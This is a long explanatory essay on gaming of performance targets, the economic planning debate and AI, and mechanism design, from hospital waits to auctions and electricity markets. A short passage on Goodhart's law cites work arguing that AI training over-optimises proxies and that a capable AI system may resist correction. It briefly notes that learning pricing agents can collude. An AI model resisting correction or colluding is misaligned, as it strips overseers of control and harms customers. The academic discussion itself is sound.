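The official figures were too favourable. In 2002–03 most trusts reported seeing 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said this had happened to them. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. Poor records and poor memories may explain part of the gap. But the survey figure had risen by eight points, so the service had improved by the patients' account.

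Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Scotland and Wales had much the same health service as England but did not adopt the penalties, so comparing them with England makes an estimate possible. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared changes in England with changes in Scotland and found that the policy cut the number of people waiting over six months by about 20 percent and the number waiting over a year by about 60 percent, though the data couldn't reveal side effects.

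In their 2008 study, Propper and colleagues looked for side effects in the records of patients whom hospitals had treated. The average wait fell by 13 days, and the longest waits fell by much more. Hospitals provided more planned treatment and no less emergency care. The study found no decline in the quality of care. Hospitals had taken some patients off the lists, temporarily or for good, but the study found no sign in the quality measures that this had damaged their health.

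*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) used Wales as the comparison and estimated that the nine-month target cut the number of people waiting between nine and twelve months at a typical English trust by 67 percent. At first, hospitals seem to have reshuffled patients to meet particular targets, which raised the average wait, though Propper and colleagues found no such reshuffling. The Welsh comparison may also overstate the policy's effect, because hospitals in Wales believed they would get extra money if they missed their targets. Even so, three studies using two comparison countries found that long waits did become less common.

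### Why a corrupted measure can still be worth using

A target can be worth having even when people game it, though gaming is often cited as proof that a target has failed. In the bonus model, gaming makes up four-fifths of the score at every rate, yet the scheme is worth having at any rate below 0.4. Judging a target requires comparing the real gain with the cost and harm of the gaming, and the share of the score that is fake doesn't show which is larger.

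The hospital studies support the reply, and so does evidence from American kidney clinics, which Medicare, the public insurer, pays partly according to quality scores. *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay* found that patients who would have lowered a clinic's score were 14.3 to 71.5 percent more likely to move to another clinic, often in ways that suggest they hadn't chosen to. It also found that, under certain conditions, the clinics worked harder and gave better care.

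Propper and colleagues suggest that targets work best where nearly everyone agrees that performance has to improve, as they did about hospital waits in 2000. That is plausible, since staff who share the goal have less reason to fake progress. But shorter waits for many people don't make up for the eye patients' loss of sight, and a study of average quality across a country could easily miss 25 people at one hospital. This defence of targets is stronger when gaming mostly wastes effort than when it shifts harm onto people whom no target covers.

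### Defences and their costs

A planner can use several measures. Suppose real effort raises two scores, and each is open to a different trick. If the planner pays half the bonus on each, the net value becomes b − 1.5b². The best rate rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the scheme is worth 0.17 instead of 0.1. Using two scores doesn't help if one trick raises both. A long list of measures is also confusing. Wales had 104 health targets in 2003–04, and Besley and colleagues report that managers weren't sure which had priority.

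Audits make gaming less effective. If they halve its effect, so that the score is a + g, the best rate rises to 0.5 and the net value to 0.25. The planner should then be willing to pay up to 0.15 per participant for audits. Statistical checks like Jacob and Levitt's cost little, and NCTQ's *Please Put Down Your Pencils. I'll Take It From Here* (2003) took them as evidence that high-stakes testing was still workable. It is harder to find an auditor who wants to detect gaming. In England nobody systematically audited the figures that trusts reported about themselves, and Bevan and Hood point out that ministers had reason not to look, since finding gaming would have undermined their claims of success. Soviet supervisors sometimes helped factories to cheat because they were judged on the same figures.

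Weaker incentives reduce gaming, but they also reduce real effort. Wales, for example, treated its waiting-time targets more as aspirations than England did. In March 2003, 16 percent of patients on Welsh waiting lists had waited more than a year, while England reported almost none.

Keeping the measure secret can also work. If a teacher doesn't know which of two scores will count, each trick helps only half the time. For a teacher who doesn't mind the risk, this has the same effect as paying on both scores, and the planner has to collect only one. Bevan and Hood thought the openness of the English system had made gaming worse. But a secret rule conflicts with Lucas's advice to take people into the planner's confidence, and the planner can change it without anyone noticing. It also may not stay secret, since applicants can learn a lot about a hidden scoring formula from who gets accepted.

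How the reward depends on the measure also matters. A fixed threshold gives those already above it no reason to do better, and ambulance services tended to meet the 75 percent target without going far beyond it. Basing next year's target on this year's result creates the *ratchet effect*. A sensible Soviet factory director beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25, because the planners would have raised the next target. This is another case of time inconsistency, because the planners would get more output by promising to leave the target alone, but want to raise it once they have seen what the factory can do.

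### How hard to push on a proxy

Another defence is to stop optimising the measure while it still tracks the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the need for this depends on the *tail* of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur.

Suppose 10,000 schools range evenly in quality from 0 to 50. Scores match quality everywhere except at ten schools, picked at random, where an error adds 100 points. A planner who rewards the top 1,000 scores chooses schools with an average quality of about 47. A planner who rewards only the top ten chooses the ten errors, whose average quality is about 25, no better than a random draw. If the ten inflated scores belong to the weakest schools, which is a real danger when those schools have the most reason to cheat, the planner rewards the ten worst schools.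 If errors were at most a point or two, the top ten scores would all belong to schools close to the best.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law *weak* when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal is independent of the gap between the measure and the goal. They also add a *benign* case, in which further optimisation keeps helping. Roughly, this case holds when very large values of the goal are more common than very large gaps.

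*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI, where training strongly optimises a formula that only approximates what the developers want. It argues that developers can't write down their true goal, so they can't know how far the formula departs from it or find in advance the point where optimisation starts to fail, and should therefore limit optimisation on principle. The mathematics supports part of this argument, but the theorems cover particular families of distributions and describe what happens as selection becomes extreme, so a planner can't use them to predict how soon trouble will start.

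Planners can also learn about the gap as they go. The Chicago retests measured it directly in a sample of classrooms, and a school system that repeated them every year could reduce the pressure on scores when scores and retests began to diverge. This works if the damage is still small and the planner can still change the rule. Maier and colleagues want a limit set in advance because they expect a sufficiently capable AI system to resist correction.

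## The planning debate: can computers replace market prices?

A school authority or a health ministry runs one service, and it buys fuel, buildings and labour at market prices. A planner who runs the whole economy has no such prices. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that this makes rational planning impossible. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price. The planner may know that a railway could go through a mountain or around it, but can't add up the cost of steel, labour and engines to compare the two routes.

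The exchange that followed is known as the socialist calculation debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI has reopened it.

### Finding prices by trial and error

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices much as a market does. The board announces a price for each good, and the managers of state factories treat the prices as given and order what they need. The board then raises the price of a good if orders exceed supply and lowers it if stocks pile up.

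Suppose the mines supply 100 tonnes of coal a week, and factories order 140 − 20p tonnes when the price is p. At a price of 1 they order 120, so they are 20 tonnes short. If the board raises the price by 0.025 for each missing tonne, the price rises to 1.5 and the shortage falls to 10. The next increase takes the price to 1.75 and cuts the shortage to 5, and the price eventually settles at 2. The board doesn't need to know the formula for the factories' orders, because it reacts only to the shortage. The price at any point is the starting price plus 0.025 times the sum of past shortages, which makes this an integral policy of the kind that Phillips later proposed for the government's budget.

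Lange's argument was awkward for his opponents because he had taken it from the standard theory of markets. Léon Walras had explained market prices by imagining an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply equals demand. Economists had shown that, under certain assumptions, these prices lead to an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. It isn't obvious why a planning board couldn't find prices in the same way.

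In the 1960s Lange went further, calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted in the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*). He suggested using a computer to solve the equations instead. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network for running the economy.

### Prices that come out of the plan

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to get prices without an auctioneer. He was one of the inventors of linear programming, a method for making a weighted sum as large as possible when the limits are also weighted sums. With invented numbers, suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 worker-weeks of labour. A tractor takes 2 tonnes and 1 worker-week, and a plough takes 1 of each. The planner values a tractor at 5 and a plough at 3:

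maximise 5 × tractors + 3 × ploughs

steel: 2 × tractors + ploughs ≤ 100

labour: tractors + ploughs ≤ 80

| Plan | Steel used | Labour used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tractors | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| 80 ploughs | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| 20 tractors and 60 ploughs | 100 | 80 | 280 |

The last plan is the best possible. With one more tonne of steel, the planner could make 21 tractors and 59 ploughs and score 282, so the tonne is worth 2. With one more worker-week instead, the planner could make at best 19 tractors and 62 ploughs and score 281, so the worker-week is worth 1. These values are called *shadow prices*, the amounts by which the best score would rise if the planner had one more unit of each resource.

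These shadow prices let planners compare the costs of different products without anyone trading steel. Mises thought only a market could make this possible. At these prices the inputs for a tractor cost 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and those for a plough cost 3. If someone designs a harrow that takes 1 tonne of steel and 2 worker-weeks, its inputs cost 4, so it is worth making only if the planner values it at more than 4. A factory manager can work this out from the two shadow prices without seeing the rest of the plan.

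But the planner had to supply the 5 and the 3. Kantorovich avoided choosing such values by fixing the proportions of the output instead, which he called a "given assortment". Fixing three ploughs to every tractor gives the same plan here, but somebody still has to choose that ratio. Shalizi (2012, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*) considers this choice one of the hardest problems with planning. A firm can aim for profit, but profit is a claim on goods that others produce, and it makes no sense for a whole economy to maximise its claims on itself. No person or committee has real preferences over millions of goods in thousands of places, and citizens would disagree about them anyway. Shalizi adds that markets also have an implicit objective function, and an unattractive one, because it counts people's needs only as far as they have money.

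### How large is the calculation?

The Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing, according to the economist Alec Nove, whom Shalizi quotes. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers could already handle an economy of about this size, because each product needs only a small number of others as direct inputs.

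If 12 million products have 100 direct inputs each, only 1.2 billion of the 144 trillion entries in the table of inputs aren't zero. The planner lists the final goods that people want, adds up the inputs for those goods, then the inputs for the inputs, and so on until the additions are negligible. Fifty rounds take 60 billion multiplications, which a computer doing a billion a second finishes in about a minute. The planner then knows how much of everything to produce, provided each product has only one recipe. Choosing between recipes, as Kantorovich wanted, requires optimisation, which is harder.

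Shalizi tried to estimate how much harder planning becomes when it accounts for location. He reckoned that good commercial software could solve a linear programme with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine, and generously rounded this down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, 12 million variables become 12 billion. Under the best guarantee he knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. Since 1,000^3.5 is about 30 billion, the solution would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

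He found no easy solution. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time. Computing only the prices and letting factories trade at them was, as far as anyone knew, just as hard as computing the plan. Splitting the problem among many computers that work mostly independently is fast, but each computer then works much like a firm, so the planner has effectively recreated the market.

The thousand years are probably far too pessimistic, though. The n^3.5 is a guarantee that covers the hardest problems of a given size. Taken literally, it implies about 6 × 10²⁴ steps for 12 million variables, which would take a desktop doing 100 billion steps a second around two million years. By Shalizi's own account real software needed minutes. The likeliest reason is the one Cockshott and Cottrell gave, that most variables in a real problem are directly connected to only a few others. Shalizi objects that everything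 in an economy competes for the same labour, but a limit on total labour adds only one equation to the problem. The answer therefore depends heavily on how solving time grows for real plans:

| If solving time grows in proportion to | 12 billion variables take |
|---|---|
| n | 17 minutes |
| n² | 12 days |
| n³ | 32 years |
| n^3.5 | 1,000 years |

A government would also use something faster than a desktop.

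On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a new algorithm for linear programming that one of its AI models had found. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists it among several advances released that day. The algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, which means that the limit on the number of operations depends on the number of variables and constraints, but not on how many digits it takes to write down the data. Mathematicians had wanted such an algorithm for decades. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, earlier methods were only weakly polynomial, so their limit also depended on the number of digits. If the planner recorded the steel in a tractor as 2.0371 tonnes instead of 2, the guarantee allowed for more operations.

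This is a major result in mathematics, but it changes little for a planner, who can stop once the plan is close to the best one. In the formula Shalizi used, going from six digits of accuracy to twelve only doubles the number of steps. The problem is large because of the number of goods and places, and a polynomial algorithm's running time can still grow as n^3.5 or faster. Theorems of this kind can also be a poor guide to practice. OpenAI proved on the same day that the textbook version of the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programmes, can't always be fast. Huiberts points out that the smallest example in the proof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and that the software people use in practice differs from the textbook version.

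The algorithm also solves only linear problems. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much with one passenger as with a hundred, and half a flight is useless. Fixed costs like this are common throughout the economy, and Shalizi notes that no general efficient method exists for problems that contain them. They also invalidate the proof that markets are efficient, so they are a reason to expect imperfect results from both planning and markets.

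### Knowledge on the spot

Friedrich Hayek's objection would stand even if the calculation took no time. He wrote in 1945 that the data for it are never, and can never be, "given" to a single mind. They consist of what millions of people know about their own circumstances, such as which truck is going home half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. In his best-known example, a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and users all over the world save tin without knowing what happened. Hayek thought the economic problem was "mainly one of rapid adaptation to changes" (quoted in Acemoglu, 2023), and that people on the spot should therefore make the decisions.

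Much of this knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* gives the example of a producer who understands the local market from years of experience but couldn't write that understanding down. Customers also may not know what they would choose until they are in the shop.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept Hayek's argument for his own time and doubt that it holds now. Walmart's head office can learn more from its sales data about what a town buys than a local shopkeeper could, and AI systems can pick up an expert's habits from recordings of the expert at work. They show what follows with a model of a café chain, in which head office or the local managers can own the cafés. Joint direction by head office multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. A manager who owns her café could walk away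 with it and keep a share α of that value without head office. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out what each side can bargain for, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is

λ/6 if head office owns the cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do.

Head office should therefore own the cafés whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If a manager could keep 20 percent of the value on her own, coordination has to raise the value by more than 60 percent. But if only the manager knows the neighbourhood's tastes and can't pass that knowledge on, head office can't coordinate the cafés without her. The managers should then own them, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once AI can record what she knows, head office should again own the cafés whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α.

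They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. This is good evidence that some knowledge has become easier to centralise, but weaker evidence about planning a country, because a café chain still buys its flour and ovens at market prices. Thinking Machines, an AI company, has argued that Hayek's objection still applies and that a centralised intelligence would fail because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" (quoted by DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

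### Sandbu, Pirrong and data that come from trade

Each new generation of computers has revived the case for economic planning. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, has said that big data will finally make a planned economy possible. The economists Boettke and Candela, quoted by the Conversable Economist (2023), consider this a repeat of Lange's proposal and describe it as putting "old wine into an irrelevant new bottle".

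The *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu put the case more boldly in August 2026, writing that AI could be "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy", which he said had never been remotely realistic until now (extract published by the International Network for Democratic Economic Planning, 2026). Lange had wanted to imitate prices, while Sandbu suggested that AI might do without them by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost". A price reduces everything people know about a good to one number, but an AI system with a record of every transaction could use far more detail.

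The economist Craig Pirrong replied to Sandbu in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on his blog Streetwise Professor. He conceded that AI might guess which car he would buy, but thought it would struggle with more private choices, such as how much income he would give up for free time, which can change from day to day. He also argued that machines break, workers find better ways to use them, and firms already have trouble finding out what their own employees know. His most important point was that Sandbu's data come from market transactions. If AI decides who gets what, "those transactions will never occur, and AI can never get that information."

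This is a strong objection to Sandbu's proposal but a weaker one to the older proposals. Lange let consumers spend their wages as they liked, and Cockshott and Cottrell have planners adjust the output of each consumer good according to its selling price, so purchases would still produce data. Pirrong observes that electricity auctions resemble Lange's board, though the auctions run on bids and offers from the participants. Trade in factories, machines and company shares would disappear, however, and that trade shows how much people are prepared to stake on their view of the future. Pirrong's claim that AI "is bound by history" also needs qualifying, because a planner can keep taking new measurements, although these will always lag somewhat, as government statistics do.

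*AI and the upside-down world* (2026), from the Dutch pension company APG, makes a better argument about the future. Few consumers were asking for an iPhone in 2006, so no record of their behaviour would have shown the demand for it. Apple had to make one to find out. AI could run experiments too, but somebody has to decide which ideas get money and when to give up on them. In a market, many investors who disagree make those decisions. The economist J. W. Mason, who wrote *Green Energy, AI, and Planning* (2026), argued in an earlier essay, *Socialize Finance* (2016), that banks are already planners because they choose which projects to fund. If he is right, the choice between markets and planning is partly about how many planners there should be. The number matters because an inventor turned down by one bank can go to another.

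### What a better computer can't fix

If the planner had a computer of unlimited speed, the thousand years of computing in Shalizi's argument would no longer be an obstacle, and Lange would have everything he asked for. Hayek would still object, because the computer wouldn't contain the facts. If AI and sensors also recorded everything anybody knows today, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would say that little remains of Hayek's objection, while Pirrong would still insist that some facts exist only because people trade. The planner would also have to get many of the facts from people who gain by misreporting them.

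In the tractor and plough example, suppose the manager of the tractor works says that a tractor takes 3 tonnes of steel instead of 2. On those figures the best plan is 10 tractors and 70 ploughs, with a score of 260 instead of 280. The manager gets 30 tonnes of steel, needs 20, and keeps 10 in case a delivery fails. The lie also lowers the shadow price of steel from 2 to 1 and raises that of labour from 1 to 2, so the planner wrongly believes that another worker would be worth more than another tonne of steel. It might train workers when it should be building a steel mill. Nothing in the calculation looks wrong, because the plan is the best one for the figures the planner received. A faster computer would not fix this, since it would produce the same plan from the same figures.

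Shalizi says of such lies that "there is no good mathematical way of dealing with this." Sensors would help, since a scale at the factory gate would reveal that tractors weigh less than the steel that supposedly went into them. But a manager who expects the scale can let the workers waste steel until each tractor actually uses 3 tonnes. A record of what a factory did can't show what it could have done with more care, and the ratchet effect gave Soviet managers good reason to hide what their factories could do.

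Soviet managers did have incentives. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* lists promotions, bonuses and transfers to Moscow for those who did well, and ruined careers for those who didn't. Drawing on the novel, the review attributes the main trouble to allocation, because good factories didn't get what they needed. This is compatible with an explanation based on incentives, since managers who face strong penalties for missing a target have a reason to exaggerate their needs, and a planner who believes the exaggerated figures will allocate badly.

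Soviet history offers only limited evidence for either side of the debate over computerised planning. In an article for the IMF (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey points out that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. But the Soviet government never came close to adopting Kantorovich's methods for the whole economy, so they were never tested at that scale.

Followers of Mises think ownership is the whole issue. The economist Saifedean Ammous, in a reply to Sandbu reproduced by the Property and Freedom Society (2026), argues that Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people while a minister in tiny socialist Estonia could not, because Amazon has owners who lose money when its plans are wrong. This argument has some merit, since a loss is hard to dispute. But most of Amazon's managers don't own much of it. They too know things that head office doesn't, and may prefer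 to keep quiet about them even though the owners have a reason to want the truth.

Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, observes that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. The objection that planners lack computing power was the weakest and has become weaker. AI has somewhat weakened the objection about knowledge where people leave records of what they do, but much less where nobody has yet tried the thing in question. Misreporting is a different problem because the planner's technology doesn't determine whether people report honestly. The manager of the tractor works will report 2 tonnes only if the planner's rewards make that more attractive than having 10 spare tonnes of steel.

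## Market design: writing rules that allow for self-interest

A bonus tied to the whole plan's score might persuade the manager of the tractor works to tell the truth. The lie lowers that score by 20 points, so the manager is better off being honest if the bonus on those points is worth more to them than the spare steel. *Mechanism design* is the study of rules under which self-interested participants produce the outcome the planner wants.

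It offers a position between the engineers and their critics. Mechanism designers accept Lucas's point that people respond to the rule, but they still optimise, and they treat the response as a constraint, much as a bridge builder treats the strength of steel. Suppose a participant privately knows v, such as the most she would pay for something. The constraint is that, for every v and every false report v′,

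benefit from reporting v ≥ benefit from reporting v′

A rule that meets this constraint when the other participants are honest is *incentive compatible*. If it meets the constraint no matter what the others report, it is also *strategy-proof*, and the planner doesn't need to know what participants believe about one another.

### Why truth can be the best bid

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three people value a painting at 10, 7 and 4. If they all bid what it is worth to them, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3. She can't see the other bids, so she has to consider what each of her own possible bids would earn against them:

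| Highest rival bid | Gain if she bids 8 | Gain if she bids 10 | Gain if she bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

For the person who values the painting at 10, bidding 10 is never worse than bidding another amount and is sometimes better. The same is true for the other two bidders if they bid what the painting is worth to them. The one who values it at 7 could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for it.

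The auction works because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what she pays. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces the general conditions for single-item auctions to the economist Roger Myerson. Raising a bid must never cause a bidder to lose the item, and the winner must pay the lowest bid that would still have won.

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays her own bid, so everyone bids less than the item is worth to them. With three bidders, whose values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, each bidder does best by bidding two-thirds of her value, provided the others do the same. The planner could instead ask bidders for their values and have a program bid two-thirds of each. A bidder would gain nothing by lying to the program, because it already bids as she would have.

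The same trick works for any rule, a result known as the *revelation principle*. If participants reach an outcome by playing their best strategies against one another, the planner can reach the same outcome with a rule under which honesty is a best strategy. Designers therefore need to search only among such rules, because if none of them achieves a goal, no other rule can.

The revelation principle assumes that the planner can commit in advance to how it will use people's reports. If a bidder expects the seller to use her report to set a higher minimum price next time, she has a reason to lie now, just as Soviet factory directors hid what they could produce.

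### Matching doctors and kidneys

In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) argued that market designers need something like an engineering literature. The simplest theory of a suspension bridge includes only gravity and perfectly rigid beams, but the builder must also account for wind, soil and metal, often using experiments or computer models. Similarly, a market designer starts with theorems about simple markets and then has to find out how much the real market differs from those simple ones.

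Alvin Roth's main example was the market for newly qualified American doctors. By the 1940s hospitals were hiring students two years before graduation, knowing little about them. Medical schools stopped this by withholding transcripts until an agreed date. Students then held on to offers while they waited for better ones, and the market ended each year in a last-minute scramble. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program. Students and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm assigns students to hospitals.

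The version in use since 1998 works roughly as follows. Suppose Ann and Ben rank City Hospital first and Mercy second, while Cal ranks Mercy first and County second. Each hospital has one place. City prefers Ben to Ann, and Mercy prefers Ann to Cal.

1. Ann and Ben apply to City, and Cal applies to Mercy. City holds Ben's application and rejects Ann's, while Mercy holds Cal's.
2. Ann applies to Mercy, which prefers her and drops Cal.
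3. Cal applies to County, which has a free place.

The hospitals commit only when the applications stop, so Ann loses nothing by trying City first. If Mercy had permanently given Cal its place in the first round, Ann would have done better to pretend Mercy was her first choice.

The result is *stable*, meaning that no student and hospital prefer each other to the matches they have. If Ann prefers City to her own match, she has already applied there, and City turned her down for someone it preferred. Without stability, students and hospitals have a reason to make deals outside the clearinghouse.

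British experience suggests that stability helps a clearinghouse survive. Regional medical markets tried eight clearinghouse schemes. Both stable ones survived, while four of the six unstable ones failed. But the regions differed in other ways, so Roth and John Kagel compared two of the algorithms in a laboratory. Twelve subjects played firms and workers, earning $4 to $16 for a match and losing $1 or $2 if they made it early. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, the experimenters introduced one for fifteen more rounds. Early matching declined under Edinburgh's stable algorithm but not under Newcastle's unstable one.

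The American market also included couples, which the theory left out. In the mid-1990s, about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year belonged to couples who wanted two jobs near each other. With couples, a stable matching may not exist, and the proof that honesty is best for applicants no longer holds. Roth and Elliott Peranson designed an algorithm that lets couples rank pairs of jobs, and ran it on lists from earlier years. It found a stable matching every time, and only about one applicant in 1,000 could have gained by submitting a different list.

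That low figure could have meant that applicants had already learned to misstate their preferences. To check, Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. In these simulations too, opportunities to gain by lying became rare as the market grew, as long as each applicant listed only a few hospitals. Roth pointed out that this was good luck that the theory hadn't predicted.

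In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted lists for 44,344 positions, according to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026). The match filled 93.5 percent of the positions, and 93.0 percent of the 1,258 couples matched. These rates depend heavily on how many applicants and positions there are, so the comparisons between algorithms are better evidence for the design.

Kidney exchange applies similar ideas to a good that nobody is allowed to buy. A patient whose relative is willing to donate but incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) lists 6,419 transplants from living donors in the United States in 2024, of which 23.4 percent, or about 1,500, were arranged through exchanges. Self-interest is a problem here too, because a hospital with two pairs that can swap with each other can arrange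 the swap itself and send the exchange only its hardest cases, which leaves fewer matches for everyone else.

### An electricity market run by an optimiser

In many wholesale electricity markets, companies offer power from their plants at stated prices, and the operator's program finds the cheapest way to meet demand. In the simplest version, the operator accepts the lowest offers first until demand is met and pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer accepted, which is the shadow price of electricity.

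Suppose demand is 140 megawatts (MW) for an hour. Firm A has one plant that can produce 100 MW at a cost of 20 per MW and another that can produce 50 MW at 30. A rival can produce 100 MW at 80.

| | Honest offers | A withholds its second plant |
|---|---|---|
| A's first plant produces | 100 | 100 |
| A's second plant produces | 40 | 0 |
| The rival produces | 0 | 40 |
| Price | 30 | 80 |
| A's profit | 1,000 | 6,000 |
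| True production cost | 3,200 | 5,200 |
| Customers pay | 4,200 | 11,200 |

The algorithm solved its problem correctly both times, since 5,200 is the lowest cost at which the plants on offer can meet demand. A could earn even more by offering its second plant at 79. It would then sell all 140 MW at that price and make 7,860. The production cost would stay at 3,200, so an auditor who looked only for wasted fuel would find nothing wrong.

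Mechanism design offers a payment rule that makes honesty A's best choice. The operator pays A the amount its presence saves everyone else. Without A, the rival would produce all it can for 8,000, and customers would go without 40 MW. If each missing megawatt costs them 100, an honest A receives 12,000 and makes a profit of 8,800. If A hides its second plant, the rival has to spend 3,200, which the operator deducts from A's payment, and A's profit drops to 6,800. A therefore bears the full 2,000 of waste it causes. But customers now pay 12,000 when A is honest, which is more than they paid when A manipulated the ordinary market. The rule gets honest offers from A but doesn't reduce its power, because the rival still can't meet demand alone.

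Long-term contracts also reduce A's incentive to withhold capacity. If A has already sold 140 MW at 30 and withholds its second plant, it must buy 40 MW at 80 to meet the contract, which turns its profit of 1,000 into a loss of 1,000. But it is hard to get A to sign at 30 if it knows what it could earn without a contract.

### California's electricity crisis

California opened a wholesale electricity market in 1998, and by the summer of 2000 it was in crisis. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) used data on plants' costs to estimate what prices would have been if no company could have influenced them. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59 percent of the increase to *market power*, a seller's ability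 to push the price above the competitive level. The rest came from higher production costs and from the profits that low-cost plants would have made even in a competitive market.

In the summer of 2000, market power cost buyers about $4.4 billion, with a standard error of $0.4 billion. Production cost $2.77 billion, compared with an estimated $2.43 billion in a competitive market, so most of the $4.4 billion went to sellers and relatively little was wasted. The $4.4 billion also includes the effects of some mistakes and faulty market rules, which the method can't separate from market power. The data end in October 2000, before the crisis was over.

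Borenstein and colleagues found that the market performed much as it had in earlier years at any given level of demand on the state's fossil-fuel plants. But imports fell, so average demand on those plants in late summer rose from 5,690 MW in 1999 to 10,007 MW in 2000. During the previous two winters, prices had been only about 2 percent above the competitive level, so anyone testing the market then would have concluded that it worked.

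Later manipulation exploited details of the rules. In 2013 a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle allegations by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission about its bidding in California and the Midwest from 2010 to 2012. According to the regulator, the company made offers that got its plants scheduled when market prices didn't cover their costs, then collected payments that market operators made to cover such losses. The company admitted the facts set out in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

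### What no rule can guarantee

In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even for a sale between two people, there may be no rule that secures every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy if both are free to refuse. Suppose a buyer's value and a seller's cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and each person knows only their own figure. They should trade whenever the value is higher than the cost. A planner can get honest reports by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, since neither person's report then affects their own price. But if the value is 80 and the cost is 50, the buyer pays 50, the seller receives 80, and the planner has to supply the other 30.

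Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule can secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy or compulsion. In this example, the best rule that avoids both allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, capturing about 84 percent of the possible gains. The loss is real but moderate, and it shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market.

Roth proved that no algorithm that always produces a stable matching can make honesty the best strategy for both hospitals and students. Suppose City holds Dan's application but would rather have Eve, while Mercy holds Eve's but would rather have Dan. City can get Eve by falsely declaring Dan unacceptable. Dan then applies to Mercy, which drops Eve, and she applies to City.

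Strategy-proof rules also don't protect against collusion, only against people who lie on their own. In the auction for the painting, the person who values it at 7 could agree to stay out. The winner would then pay 4 instead of 7, and the two could share the 3 they had saved. Before Britain's auction of mobile phone licences, its designers feared that the four existing operators would divide the four licences among themselves. The government added a fifth licence to attract newcomers, and the auction raised record revenue. Electricity companies compete in the same market every day and have similar costs, which makes collusion easier, though Borenstein and colleagues didn't test for it in California. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists collusion between learning agents among the field's recent subjects.

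Finally, people sometimes misreport even when they have nothing to gain. Subjects in laboratory second-price auctions often bid more than the item is worth to them. In Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology, Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found applicants who ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one. They may have thought that asking for money would hurt their chances, which was not true under that algorithm. A proof that honesty is best won't help applicants who don't know about it or don't believe it. Clear explanations may help, and *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests different explanations on language models that bid against one another in groups of three.

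### Auctions designed by machine learning

Myerson worked out which auction earns the seller the most for a single item. In simple cases it is a second-price auction with a minimum price. If two bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, a minimum of 50 raises average revenue from 33 to 42, although the item then goes unsold a quarter of the time. Nobody has found a general solution for even two items and two bidders.

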